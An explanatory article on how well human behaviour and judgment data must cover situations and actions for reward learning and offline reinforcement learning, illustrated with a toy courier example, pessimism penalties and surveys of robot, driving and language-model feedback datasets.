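# What coverage of human behavior data reward learning needs

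## What is coverage, and where does reward learning meet it?

Reward learning uses people's behavior or judgments to infer a numerical measure of what they want. This measure, called the reward, becomes the target for a machine that chooses actions, such as a robot, a car or a language model. Engineers use reward learning when nobody can write the target down. For example, a competent driver trades speed against comfort and safety without giving any of them a numerical weight, and it is easier to record the driver than to guess the weights.

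Such records have systematic gaps. Good drivers stay out of ditches, so a log of good driving holds almost nothing about ditches. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that a given way of behaving would produce. The concept comes from the theory of offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn a good way of acting from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains why this restriction makes sense in medicine, online education or recommendation, where the patients, students and users are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of them are hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments on them can do real damage while it is still learning, so it is safer to learn from logs of normal operation.

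### States, actions and visit frequencies

A state is the situation in which a decision falls, and an action is one of the options open there. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward attaches a number to each action in each state, and the horizon is the number of steps before an episode ends. In the notation of Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, $r_h(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so, and $H$ is the horizon. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

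$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

Every policy also has a pattern of visits. It reaches some states often and others never, and its early choices determine which later situations it has to deal with. The visit frequency is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ and taking action $a$ there:

$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \Pr(s_h = s,\ a_h = a \mid \pi)$$

Where the step does not matter, $d_\pi(s,a)$ is enough.

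A courier at a crossing can take three routes. The path around earns 0 at both steps. Cutting across a lawn earns +1 for the time saved, then −2 for the mud. Crossing the railway tracks earns +1 for the time saved, then −11 for a collision, since a train always comes in this toy world. Over the horizon of two steps, the totals are 0, −1 and −10. With a horizon of one step, the lawn and the tracks would tie at +1 and beat the path, because the penalties come only at the second step.

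The courier's employer has a log of 10,000 deliveries. The courier took the path in 9,500 of them, the lawn in 500, and the tracks in none.

### The coverage ratio

Write $\mu(s,a)$ for the share of the data in which state $s$ and action $a$ occur. The coverage ratio of a policy is the largest factor by which the policy's visits outrun the data:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

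In a problem with several steps, the maximum is also taken over the steps. Jiang and Xie count 0/0 as 0, so a situation that appears in neither the policy's behavior nor the data doesn't raise the maximum, and they count any positive number divided by 0 as infinite. Researchers call this maximum ratio the concentrability coefficient, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) traces it to work by Munos in 2003. It is never below 1, because both sets of frequencies add up to 1 and so the policy's frequencies can't all be lower than the data's.

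| Route | Rewards | Total | Records | Ratio for always taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0, then 0 | 0 | 9,500 | 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 |
| Lawn | +1, then −2 | −1 | 500 | 1/0.05 = 20 |
| Tracks | +1, then −11 | −10 | 0 | 1/0 = infinite |

The second step changes nothing here, because each route leads to a different place, so the frequencies carry over. Chen and colleagues show that when there is only one choice to make, the ratio for always taking an option is 1 divided by that option's share of the data. Dividing the size of the dataset by this ratio gives the number of records that are relevant to the policy. For the lawn, that is 10,000 / 20 = 500 records.

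Because the definition takes a maximum, a single rare event can determine the ratio. A policy that takes the path 999 times in 1,000 and the tracks once has an infinite ratio on the courier's log, even though it is closer to the courier's habits than a policy of always taking the lawn. Adding one record of a tracks crossing lowers the ratio to about 10, but one record is little evidence about anything that varies. A finite ratio means that learning is possible with enough data of the same kind, and a larger ratio means that more data is needed. The formula does not include reward, so a log of 10,000 crossings that all ended in collisions would still cover the tracks perfectly.

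The courier's log has single-policy coverage because it represents one policy of interest, always taking the path, very well. It lacks all-policy coverage, which requires a finite bound on the ratio for every policy under consideration. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, shows how demanding this is with the board game Go, where almost every combination of state and action is reachable under some policy, so a dataset would have to contain nearly all of them. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a range of datasets, from pure expert data, where the ratio for the best policy is exactly 1, to data with uniform coverage, which includes actions that no satisfactory policy would take. They place human demonstrations among the narrow datasets.

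It also matters whether the ratio is computed for single steps or for whole sequences of steps. Jiang and Xie use an environment with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing between the actions with equal probability. For a policy that always picks the first action, the ratio per step is 2. Random choice produces that policy's whole sequence with probability $1/2^H$ over a horizon of $H$ steps, so the ratio for whole sequences is $2^H$, which is more than a million at a horizon of 20. The ratio per step is never larger than the ratio for whole sequences, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* notes that the gap can be exponential. At the courier's crossing the two ratios are equal, since there is only one real choice. They can differ when people judge long courses of action as a whole.

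The same idea applies to language models if we treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) measures coverage as the probability that a pre-trained model places on high-quality responses. According to the paper, this coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training and best-of-N sampling to succeed. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the best. If only one response to a prompt is good and the model produces it once in twenty tries, the ratio for always giving that response is 20, the same as for the lawn.

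### Records of behavior and records of judgment

Offline reinforcement learning usually assumes that the data include rewards. Each record that Jiang and Xie analyze holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Chen and colleagues go further for multi-step problems and assume that the learner knows the reward function. If the courier's log had a column for rewards, the 500 lawn deliveries would show +1 and then −2, making it clear that the lawn is a mistake. Reward learning has no such column, so it has to infer the rewards from what people did or from what they think.

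Demonstrations and everyday choices are records of behavior. We can infer a reward from them only by assuming something about how people choose, for example that a courier takes better routes more often. Under that assumption, the log is evidence about all three routes, including the one across the tracks, because the courier could have crossed them and did not. But the courier may dread the trains, a fence may block the way, or the courier may never have thought of crossing, and we can't tell from the log which of these explains the missing crossings.

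Comparisons and ratings record people's judgments, and people can judge acts they would never perform. A dispatcher who is shown sketches of the lawn route and the tracks route can immediately say which is better, without a collision having to happen. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalize this difference in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. A comparison can rank any two courses of action that are possible in an environment. A demonstration only compares the chosen course with its alternatives from the same starting point, and doesn't rank those alternatives against each other. For example, knowing that the path is better than both the lawn and the tracks doesn't tell us whether the lawn is better than the tracks.

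They also study two kinds of feedback that fall in between. In an emergency stop, a person halts the machine partway, and in a correction, a person supplies a better version of what the machine just did. Both produce records that contain unwanted behavior, but the machine has to behave that way first.

Whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on the number of queries. In a small grid world, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed the range of possible rewards the most with five queries, since each one implies that the chosen course beats every alternative. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it the most.

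Learning from people's judgments still has a coverage problem, because someone has to choose what to ask about. In about 90 percent of random pairs of deliveries from the courier's log, both deliveries follow the same route, and no pair includes the tracks. Larian and colleagues ran into this problem in a grid world where stepping on lava was by far the worst thing an agent could do. Randomly chosen pairs of routes rarely differed in lava contact, so many comparisons gave little information about it. Emergency stops, which cluster at the edge of the lava, worked better there than random comparisons.

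### Acting well here, or knowing the reward elsewhere

How much these gaps matter depends on what the learner is for. One goal is a policy that does well in the setting the data came from. For the courier, a learner can meet this goal by copying the most common choice, which is to take the path. That collects 0, and no policy can do better, so the learner doesn't need to know the value of the tracks. Chen and colleagues remark that when the ratio for the best policy is close to 1, imitation may be enough.

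The other goal is a reward that remains right under new policies or in new environments. Suppose a flood closes the path. The courier must now choose between −1 and −10, and the rule "take the path" is useless. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives this as the general reason for wanting a reward. An expert's policy can fail in a changed environment, whereas the expert's reward would still identify the right behavior. But many rewards explain the same behavior, and these can lead to different policies once the environment changes.

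An obvious response is to collect more data at the crossing, tracks and all. That helps with the flood. It does not always suffice, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the learner knows that three things matter, namely time saved, mud and collisions, and somehow learns the exact total for every route. The path gives 0 whatever the weights are. The other two routes give two equations in three unknowns:

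$$w_{\text{time}} + w_{\text{mud}} = -1, \qquad w_{\text{time}} + w_{\text{collision}} = -10$$

The true weights (+1, −2, −11) satisfy both equations, but so do the weights (−1, 0, −9), under which saving time is bad and mud is harmless. At this crossing the two rewards agree on every route and every policy. Suppose the city then lays a boardwalk over the lawn, so that the courier can cut across and stay dry. The true reward for doing so is +1, so the courier should take the shortcut, but under the other weights it is −1 and the courier would stay on the path. No number of further deliveries at the old crossing could have revealed the error, because the shortcut there was always muddy.

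Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If some combination of features never varies independently across the routes possible in one environment, even unlimited ideal feedback from that environment leaves the reward ambiguous. This ambiguity can matter in another environment where the combination does vary.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows when policies can be compared without knowing the exact reward. It assumes a noisy-choice model, in which people take better actions more often but take every action sometimes. Under that model, any reward consistent with the observed behavior and the environment's dynamics gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the weight on future rewards stay fixed. One such reward is the logarithm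 of the observed choice frequencies. The exact reward becomes necessary for other questions, such as how a policy would perform under different dynamics.

This helps with the first goal, but it depends on the assumption that every action has a nonzero probability. The courier's log contains no crossings of the tracks, so the estimated probability of crossing them is zero, and the logarithm of zero can't be used as a reward. Because the log doesn't cover the tracks, we can't use it to make comparisons with policies that cross them, even at the old crossing.

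For the second goal, a dataset may therefore need acts that a good policy avoids, and also environments in which things that usually occur together occur separately. Larian and colleagues tested the value of varied environments in simulation. They generated 50 grid layouts with a shared reward, held out ten, and gave a learner the same number of queries either at random across the training layouts or in layouts selected because each revealed something about the reward that the others did not. On the ten unseen layouts, the reward learned from selected layouts led to optimal behavior, while the reward learned from random queries led to clearly suboptimal behavior. The simulated teacher knew the exact reward and how every training layout worked, so the experiment shows that a small, well-chosen dataset can be enough, but finding that dataset is harder for someone who does not yet know the reward.

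## How much coverage does offline reinforcement learning need when rewards are recorded?

Suppose the courier's log does record rewards. Each delivery's total reward now varies a little around the total given earlier, because traffic and weather vary, and the employer knows that it is always between −10 and +1. The obvious method is to average the recorded totals for each route and choose the route with the highest average. The path ranks above the lawn, with an average of about 0 compared with about −1. The tracks have no average because the log contains no deliveries that cross them. If the programmer assigns them a 0, they tie with the path, and the learner has no reason to avoid them.

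### Why the highest estimate goes wrong

Having very few records is almost as bad as having none. Suppose the courier had cut across the lawn only once, on a morning when the ground was frozen, and earned a total of +1. The lawn's average is then +1, which is higher than the path's, so the learner sends every later courier through the mud. Choosing the option with the highest estimate favors estimates that are too high by chance, and estimates are least accurate where there are the fewest records.

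Errors in value estimates average out to zero for a policy fixed in advance, but not for one chosen by looking at those estimates, because the choice and the errors come from the same data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation. In the paper's illustration, every option is really worth 0, and each estimate is off by random noise whose variance is 1 divided by the option's number of records. The highest estimate is then the largest of these noise terms, and it can easily come from an option with a single record.

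Choosing the option with the highest average recorded reward can fail even when the data cover the best option well. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider a problem in which the best option always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If an inferior option is recorded only once and happens to give 1, its average is higher than the best option's. They prove that for every dataset size from 500 records upward, there is a problem of this general kind in which the best option has a coverage ratio of at most 1.1, but the highest-average rule still falls short of the best option's reward by almost 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

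When decisions take several steps, Jiang and Xie trace the loss to errors in the value estimates, both on the states and actions that the best policy visits and on those that the learned policy visits. Requiring data that cover the best policy is reasonable, since nobody can learn it from nothing. But the learned policy depends on the random data, so nobody can check in advance that the data cover it. This is why early proofs required all-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover every policy the method might return. Their bound on the loss grows with $\sqrt{\max_\pi C_\pi / n}$, where $n$ is the number of records and the maximum is over all those policies.

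In some environments, no dataset of reasonable size can meet this condition. Suppose the environment is a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different end point. With two actions and 20 steps, there are more than a million end points. The data must be divided among them, so at least one policy has a ratio above a million however the data were collected. Jiang and Xie also describe a more favorable case, in which $d$ features govern the dynamics linearly. If there are $A$ actions, some data distribution keeps every policy's ratio at or below $A \times d$, but someone would still have to find that distribution and collect data from it.

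### Subtracting a penalty

Pessimism changes the rule for choosing. The learner values each option at the low end of what the data allow and takes the option whose low end is highest. For a single choice, Rashidinejad and colleagues get the low end by subtracting a penalty from the average. With rewards that span a range $R$, $A$ options and an accepted error probability of $\delta$, the penalty is

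$$b(a) = R\sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}}$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of records of option $a$. It shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many records halve it. An option with no records gets the largest penalty. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty of the same shape at every step of a longer problem, and treats an option with no records as if it had one.

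The courier's totals span 11 points and there are three routes. With $\delta$ at 5 percent, the penalty is about $17/\sqrt{n}$. No estimate needs to go below −10, because the employer knows that the total can't be lower than that.

| Route | Records | Average | Penalty | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 9,500 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Lawn | 500 | −1 | 0.76 | −1.76 |
| Lawn, if tried only on the frozen morning | 1 | +1 | 17 | −10 |
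| Tracks | 0 | none | full | −10 |

The path wins in either version of the log. The argument for why this works in general takes three steps. Write $r$ for the true average, $\hat r$ for the recorded one, $a^*$ for the best option and $\hat a$ for the option the learner takes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every recorded average is within its penalty of the truth. In that case:

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2b(a^*)$$

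The first inequality holds because the estimate for $\hat a$ is too high by at most $b(\hat a)$. The second holds because the learner chose the option whose low end was highest, and the third because the estimate for $a^*$ is too low by at most $b(a^*)$. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best option, or 0.35 for the courier.

The penalties of the lawn and the tracks no longer appear in the bound on the loss. By the same reasoning, a learner that picks the option with the highest average can lose up to $b(a^*) + b(\hat a)$, and since $\hat a$ could be any option, every option needs a small penalty. With pessimism, only $a^*$ needs one, a condition called single-policy coverage. The data contain roughly $N/C$ records of $a^*$, where $N$ is the total number of records and $C$ is the coverage ratio of $a^*$ alone, so the loss shrinks as $\sqrt{C/N}$.

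### The bound for longer problems

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to several steps by working backward. At the last step, the learner estimates the reward of each action in each state, subtracts a penalty and keeps the best result as the value of that state. At the step before, it adds the estimated reward to the value of the state that follows and subtracts another penalty. It repeats this back to the start, so a low value in a later state lowers the value of the actions that lead to it. If the log had thousands of records of stepping onto the tracks for +1 but none of what came next, the learner would give the second step its worst possible value, −11, and would still stay off the tracks.

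The resulting bound has the same form as the one for a single choice:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Here $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty at step $h$, and the average is over the situations that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits. The penalties keep the learner's estimates from exceeding the true values, which removes the error along the learned policy's visits. The error along the best policy's visits remains, and Jin and colleagues show that no method can remove it.

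The theorem requires that, with high probability, the penalty exceeds the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. It also requires the recorded rewards and next states to come from the environment in which the policy will act. The actions in the log can have been chosen in any way. The bound still holds when coverage is poor, but the penalties can then be large enough to make it useless.

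Counting records works when there are few states. In a large problem most states occur once or never, and the learner has to work with a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions, which assign a long-run value to each action in each state. A penalty based on each policy's coverage ratio would be the natural replacement, but to compute the ratio we would need the policy's visit frequencies, and these depend on dynamics that nobody knows. Jiang and Xie describe a way around this. For each policy, the learner keeps every value function in $\mathcal F$ that is consistent with the data and scores the policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. It then returns the policy with the highest score. For any comparison policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

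$$V^{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

In this version the episode has no fixed end. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration. Besides coverage of $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$, the bound requires two assumptions about $\mathcal F$. First, the class must contain the true value function of every policy in $\Pi$, which is called realizability. Second, the class must contain the result of updating any of its functions by one step under $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$, where the update adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. This second condition, called Bellman completeness, is awkward because adding functions to the class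 can break it.

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, avoid assuming Bellman completeness by using candidate models of the environment's dynamics. Their learner keeps the models that fit the data and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. If the true dynamics are among the candidates, the learned policy competes with every policy the data covers, including policies whose choices depend on the whole history. They concede that requiring the true dynamics to be among the candidate models is usually stronger than requiring the true value function to be among candidate value functions.

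### From expert data to uniform data

In the bounds so far, the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A log of pure expert behavior allows a faster rate, and Rashidinejad and colleagues derive how the rate changes as the ratio $C$ of the best policy rises from 1. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the horizon. $S$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of records.

| Problem | Loss under pessimism | Least loss any method can guarantee |
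|---|---|---|
| One state, one step | $\sqrt{C/N}$ | $\sqrt{C/N}$ if $C \ge 2$; exponentially small in $N$ if $C < 2$ |
| Several states, one step | $\sqrt{S(C-1)/N} + S/N$ | the same |
| Several states and steps | $S/N$ if $C$ is within about $1/N$ of 1, otherwise $\sqrt{SC/N}$ | $\sqrt{S(C-1)/N} + S/N$ |

In the middle row, the term $S/N$ comes from states in which the best action never appears in the log, so the learner has no data on that action. The other term comes from noise in the rewards. It vanishes when $C = 1$, because a log of pure expert behavior contains no competing actions to confuse with the right one. With 100 states, 10,000 records and rewards between 0 and 1, the two terms sum to 0.01 at $C = 1$, about 0.03 at $C = 1.05$ and about 0.45 at $C = 20$, ignoring constants. The learner doesn't need to know which kind of log it has.

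The top row covers the courier, whose crossing is a single state, and copying the most common choice is hard to beat there. The courier takes the path 95 percent of the time, and under a bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove, copying has less than a one in ten million chance of getting it wrong after 20 deliveries. The guarantee for pessimism is twice the path's penalty, which doesn't fall below the gap of 1 between the path and the lawn until the log holds about 1,160 path deliveries. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no single setting of the penalty achieves the best rate for both kinds of log. A very large penalty turns pessimism into copying, which fails once the best option makes up less than half of the records. A penalty near zero amounts to choosing the option with the highest average.

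Copying also fails when there are several states, even with a ratio close to 1. In a log with a ratio of 1.1, wrong actions can outnumber right ones in states that make up as much as about a tenth of the best policy's visits. A learner that copies the majority gets those states wrong however long the log becomes, while a pessimistic learner uses the recorded rewards and gets them right once the log is long enough.

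For problems with several steps, a gap remained between the two columns when the ratio was slightly above 1, as it would be for a log of mostly good behavior. In 2021 Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that pessimism reaches the lower bound there too. This is hard to prove because each estimate includes the estimated value of the next state, so an action with many records can still look worse than one with few.

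The opposite extreme is uniform data, with the courier's 10,000 deliveries split equally among the three routes. Every route would then have a ratio of 3 and about 3,333 records. The path's penalty would rise from 0.17 to 0.29, so the log would be slightly worse for choosing the path. It would give an accurate value for the tracks, but collecting that data would involve 3,333 collisions.

### Coverage through features

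Records of one action can help estimate the reward of another if the reward depends on features that the actions share. Suppose, as in the flood example, that a delivery's total is a weighted sum of time saved, mud and collisions, and that the log gives only the total. The features, in that order, are (0, 0, 0) for the path, (1, 1, 0) for the lawn and (1, 0, 1) for the tracks. Now suppose 500 of the path deliveries instead went along a muddy towpath that saves no time. Its features are (0, 1, 0) and its total is −2.

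The learner can value the boardwalk from that example even though the courier never took it in this log. The boardwalk's features, (1, 0, 0), are the lawn's minus the towpath's, so its total must be −1 − (−2) = +1.

Jin and colleagues build this into the penalty. They collect the feature vectors $\phi$ of all the records in a data matrix,

$$\Lambda = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and set the penalty to $\beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, with $\beta$ a scaling constant. If every action has a feature of its own, this goes back to a penalty of about $\beta/\sqrt{n}$. For the boardwalk, $\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ comes to about 1/250, so its penalty is what 250 deliveries over the boardwalk itself would have given. For the tracks it is about 1, which is no better than a single record. The collision feature is zero in the whole log, and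 no combination of the recorded routes can produce it. The 9,000 remaining path deliveries add nothing to the matrix, since all their features are zero.

The coverage ratio has a counterpart in features, which Uehara and Sun call the relative condition number. Let $\Sigma_\pi$ be the average of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the policy's visits, and $\Sigma_D$ the same average over the data. The ratio is then

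$$\max_{u}\; \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma_\pi u}{u^{\top}\Sigma_D u}$$

where $u$ runs over all directions in feature space. It is finite if the data vary in every direction that the policy uses. For always taking the boardwalk it is 40, where the ordinary coverage ratio is infinite, and 10,000 / 40 gives the 250 records again. Directions that the policy never uses don't matter, so the missing collisions do no harm here. A stricter condition, which Che calls feature coverage, requires variation in all directions and corresponds to all-policy coverage.

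The penalty is reliable only if the learner has the right features. Suppose the boardwalk is slippery when wet, but the features leave that out. The true value might be −3, and the learner would still predict +1. More deliveries over the lawn and the towpath would shrink the penalty without correcting the prediction, because the penalty measures only how often each direction was tested in the log, not whether the features include everything that matters. The problem is harder to see with neural networks. Jiang and Xie report that practitioners often treat the outputs of a network's last layer as the features and compute the same penalty from them, which voids the guarantee.

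### Lower bounds for function approximation

Even correct features can be insufficient when there are several steps. Che reports a result by Wang and colleagues for problems with $H$ steps in which the value of every policy is exactly linear in $d$ known features and the data vary in every direction. These conditions would be enough for ordinary prediction, but here any algorithm may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to get within 0.5 of the best policy. With 20 features and 20 steps, that is $10^{20}$ records. The usual methods estimate the value of each step from their own estimate for the next, and in the worst case the error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ at each step. Jiang and Xie cite a classic example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which such estimates diverge even with infinite data and a single feature that can represent the true value function exactly.

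Better coverage alone doesn't solve this either. Che reports that Foster and colleagues constructed problems in which the ratio of every policy is at most 16 and the class contains every policy's value function, yet the number of records needed grows with the cube root of the number of states. The cause is data about situations that no policy can reach. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot that somebody put on a shelf and recorded there. The robot could never get onto the shelf by itself, but the learner can't detect that, and the shelf records distort its estimates.

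Che's overview lists which combinations of assumptions are enough for the required number of records to grow only polynomially with the number of features and actions, the horizon and the desired accuracy.

| What the function class can represent | Coverage | Data | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of every policy | All feature directions | Any | No |
| Value of every policy | All-policy | Any | No |
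| Value of every policy | All-policy | Whole episodes from a real policy | Yes |
| Every one-step update (Bellman completeness) | All-policy | Any | Yes |
| Linear rewards and dynamics | Single-policy | Whole episodes from a real policy | Yes |
| Linear one-step updates, with fixed linear rewards | Single-policy | Any | Yes |
| Value of one policy | Single-policy | Whole episodes from a real policy | No |

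All the results in the rows that require only single-policy coverage depend on strong assumptions about the environment or the function class. Logs of human behavior at least consist of whole episodes, which rules out the example of the robot on the shelf. Che suspects that whole episodes would be enough if the data also had single-policy coverage and the function class contained every policy's value function, but knew of no proof as of 2025.

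### Competing with covered policies

All of these guarantees compare the learned policy with policies that the data cover. If the log misses the best policy, the learner can still do about as well as the best policy the log covers, which for the courier's employer is taking the path. Suppose, however, that the railway closed years ago and crossing the tracks is safe, for a total of +1. The log would be the same, so the low end for the tracks would still be −10, and the learner would still take the path and earn one point less on every delivery. The guarantee would still hold, because the log doesn't cover crossing the tracks.

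The −10 came from the employer's assumption about the worst possible total, not from an estimate of what happens on the tracks. With an assumed worst case of −1,000, the table would show −1,000. The number works well enough as a reason to stay on the path, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on a footbridge, or for choosing between the tracks and another unrecorded route after a flood. The values of covered policies can mislead too. Jiang and Xie point out that under their weakest coverage condition, the learner can estimate a policy's total correctly but get the values of individual states wrong, because errors in different states can cancel out in the total. Getting the individual values right requires data that satisfy a stronger condition.

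These results also depend on the reward column. The penalties allow for noise in the recorded rewards, and a learner can be pessimistic about inferred rewards too. Without recorded or inferred rewards, however, it has no average to subtract a penalty from, even for the path that the courier took 9,500 times.

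## How narrow is the behavior that feedback datasets record?

The courier's log contains one good habit and an occasional lapse. Real feedback datasets are far larger and more varied, but their collectors often make an effort to keep lapses out. How much bad behavior remains depends on who acted, who judged the result, and which records someone removed before release.

### Robot demonstrations

Most robot datasets come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. For *DROID* (2024), Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues had 50 people at 13 institutions do this in 564 scenes and mark whether each attempt succeeded. They recorded 76,000 successes and about 16,000 failures, a failure rate of roughly 17 percent. The release includes the failures, but the dataset's stated size does not.

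Later users can reduce that share to zero. *MolmoAct2* (2026) presents a robot control model and a filtered version of DROID for training it. The filtered version has 74,604 episodes, all successful and free of long pauses.

Wu, Hou and colleagues (2024) released 107,000 successful episodes in *RoboMIND*, along with 5,000 failures and notes on their causes, so failures make up about 4.5 percent of the total. For the sequel, *RoboMIND 2.0*, which has 310,000 episodes from two-armed robots, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up an inspection with twelve criteria. Staff review the videos and mark violations for discarding, correction or re-collection. Three criteria cover frozen images and other technical faults. The other nine cover how the operator carried out the task, such as bumping into things, dropping an object outside its target, or needing a second attempt to grasp it. If an operator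 misses a cup and then picks it up, the episode records both a mistake and its correction, and the inspection flags it for that reason. Operators also get direct feedback on problems found in a daily sample, so the inspection changes how they act as well as what the dataset keeps.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends discarding corrupted recordings but keeping valid failures. According to another survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), most robot datasets are still strongly biased toward successful experts.

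Collectors also choose their demonstrators. *RoboDrop* (2026), which introduces a method for removing poor training episodes, uses 100 new episodes for each of four tasks. Proficient operators recorded 80 of each 100, and non-experts recorded the other 20. The non-expert episodes include failed grasps and inefficient motions, and were meant to test whether the method could find them.

All this makes sense for behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, because a policy that copies everything also copies the failures. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) built the largest open teleoperation dataset for this purpose, with 134,806 episodes and 3,553 hours across 195 tasks. They separately released more than 100 hours of scored attempts by their trained policies. These attempts may be more informative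 for learning a reward than their small share of the data suggests.

### Driving logs

Even unfiltered driving data contains few bad situations, because drivers avoid them. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out that an expert rarely comes close to breaking a rule. But a learned value function needs examples on both sides of a boundary to locate it. *RCG* (2025) notes that safety-critical events are nearly absent from large driving logs, a problem researchers call the curse of rarity.

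One response is to search the logs for unusual situations. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, did this at Waymo, which operates self-driving cars. In one set of logs covering about 6.4 million miles, they used automatic rules to select 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those. Their dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, from both human and autonomous driving. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes 20,000 clips that experts confirmed as difficult, with no category for normal driving.

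But a rare situation can still contain ordinary good behavior. The share of the data in which a state and action occur is a product of two factors:

$$\mu(s,a) = \mu(s)\,\mu(a \mid s)$$

Searching for unusual situations raises $\mu(s)$ for those situations. It does little to change $\mu(a \mid s)$, the frequency of each action in a given situation, because a good driver who sees a scooter fall over ahead will brake or steer around it. Even with a thousand such clips, the coverage ratio would still be infinite for a policy that hits the scooter.

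Xu and colleagues fill part of this gap with human ratings. At a critical moment in a clip, a model proposes up to 64 ways to drive the next five seconds. Software narrows these to about a dozen, and trained raters choose three and score them from 0 to 10. At least one of the three must score 6 or more, the threshold for acceptable driving, while the lowest-ranked one often scores below 6. Waymo has released these ratings only for the validation set, which has 479 segments and 1,437 rated trajectories.

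Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Case for Negative Data* that driving systems learn mostly from incident-free data, although reports of real crashes contain the contrasting examples this data lacks. The reports are unstructured third-person accounts and are hard to match to what a car's sensors would have recorded.

### Text from people and from models

A written demonstration for a language model pairs a prompt with a response worth imitating. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, show that ordinary fine-tuning on such pairs is behavior cloning, where each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their examples of possible sources include doctors' prescriptions and expert customer support. Such a dataset is meant to contain no bad responses. In their 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement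 Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, they note that a learner restricted to a fixed set of demonstrations can't explore behavior absent from them.

Language models can also write demonstrations. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started their experiments from a model fine-tuned on 200,000 examples from UltraChat, a dataset generated with ChatGPT. Developers had already trained ChatGPT to avoid many kinds of bad answer, so the demonstrations also lack whatever that training suppressed.

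Comparison datasets look broader, since every pair without a tie includes a response judged worse than the other. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. In three of the four subject areas, annotators most often judged one response "better" rather than "slightly better", so the pairs show real differences in quality.

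The dataset leaves out much of the harmful, very poor and disputed material, though. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses. They also dropped pairs if even one annotator thought that neither response was valid, or if the annotators disagreed strongly. Each step makes the labels more reliable, but a reward model trained on the remaining data has to extrapolate to predict how people would judge the kinds of material they removed.

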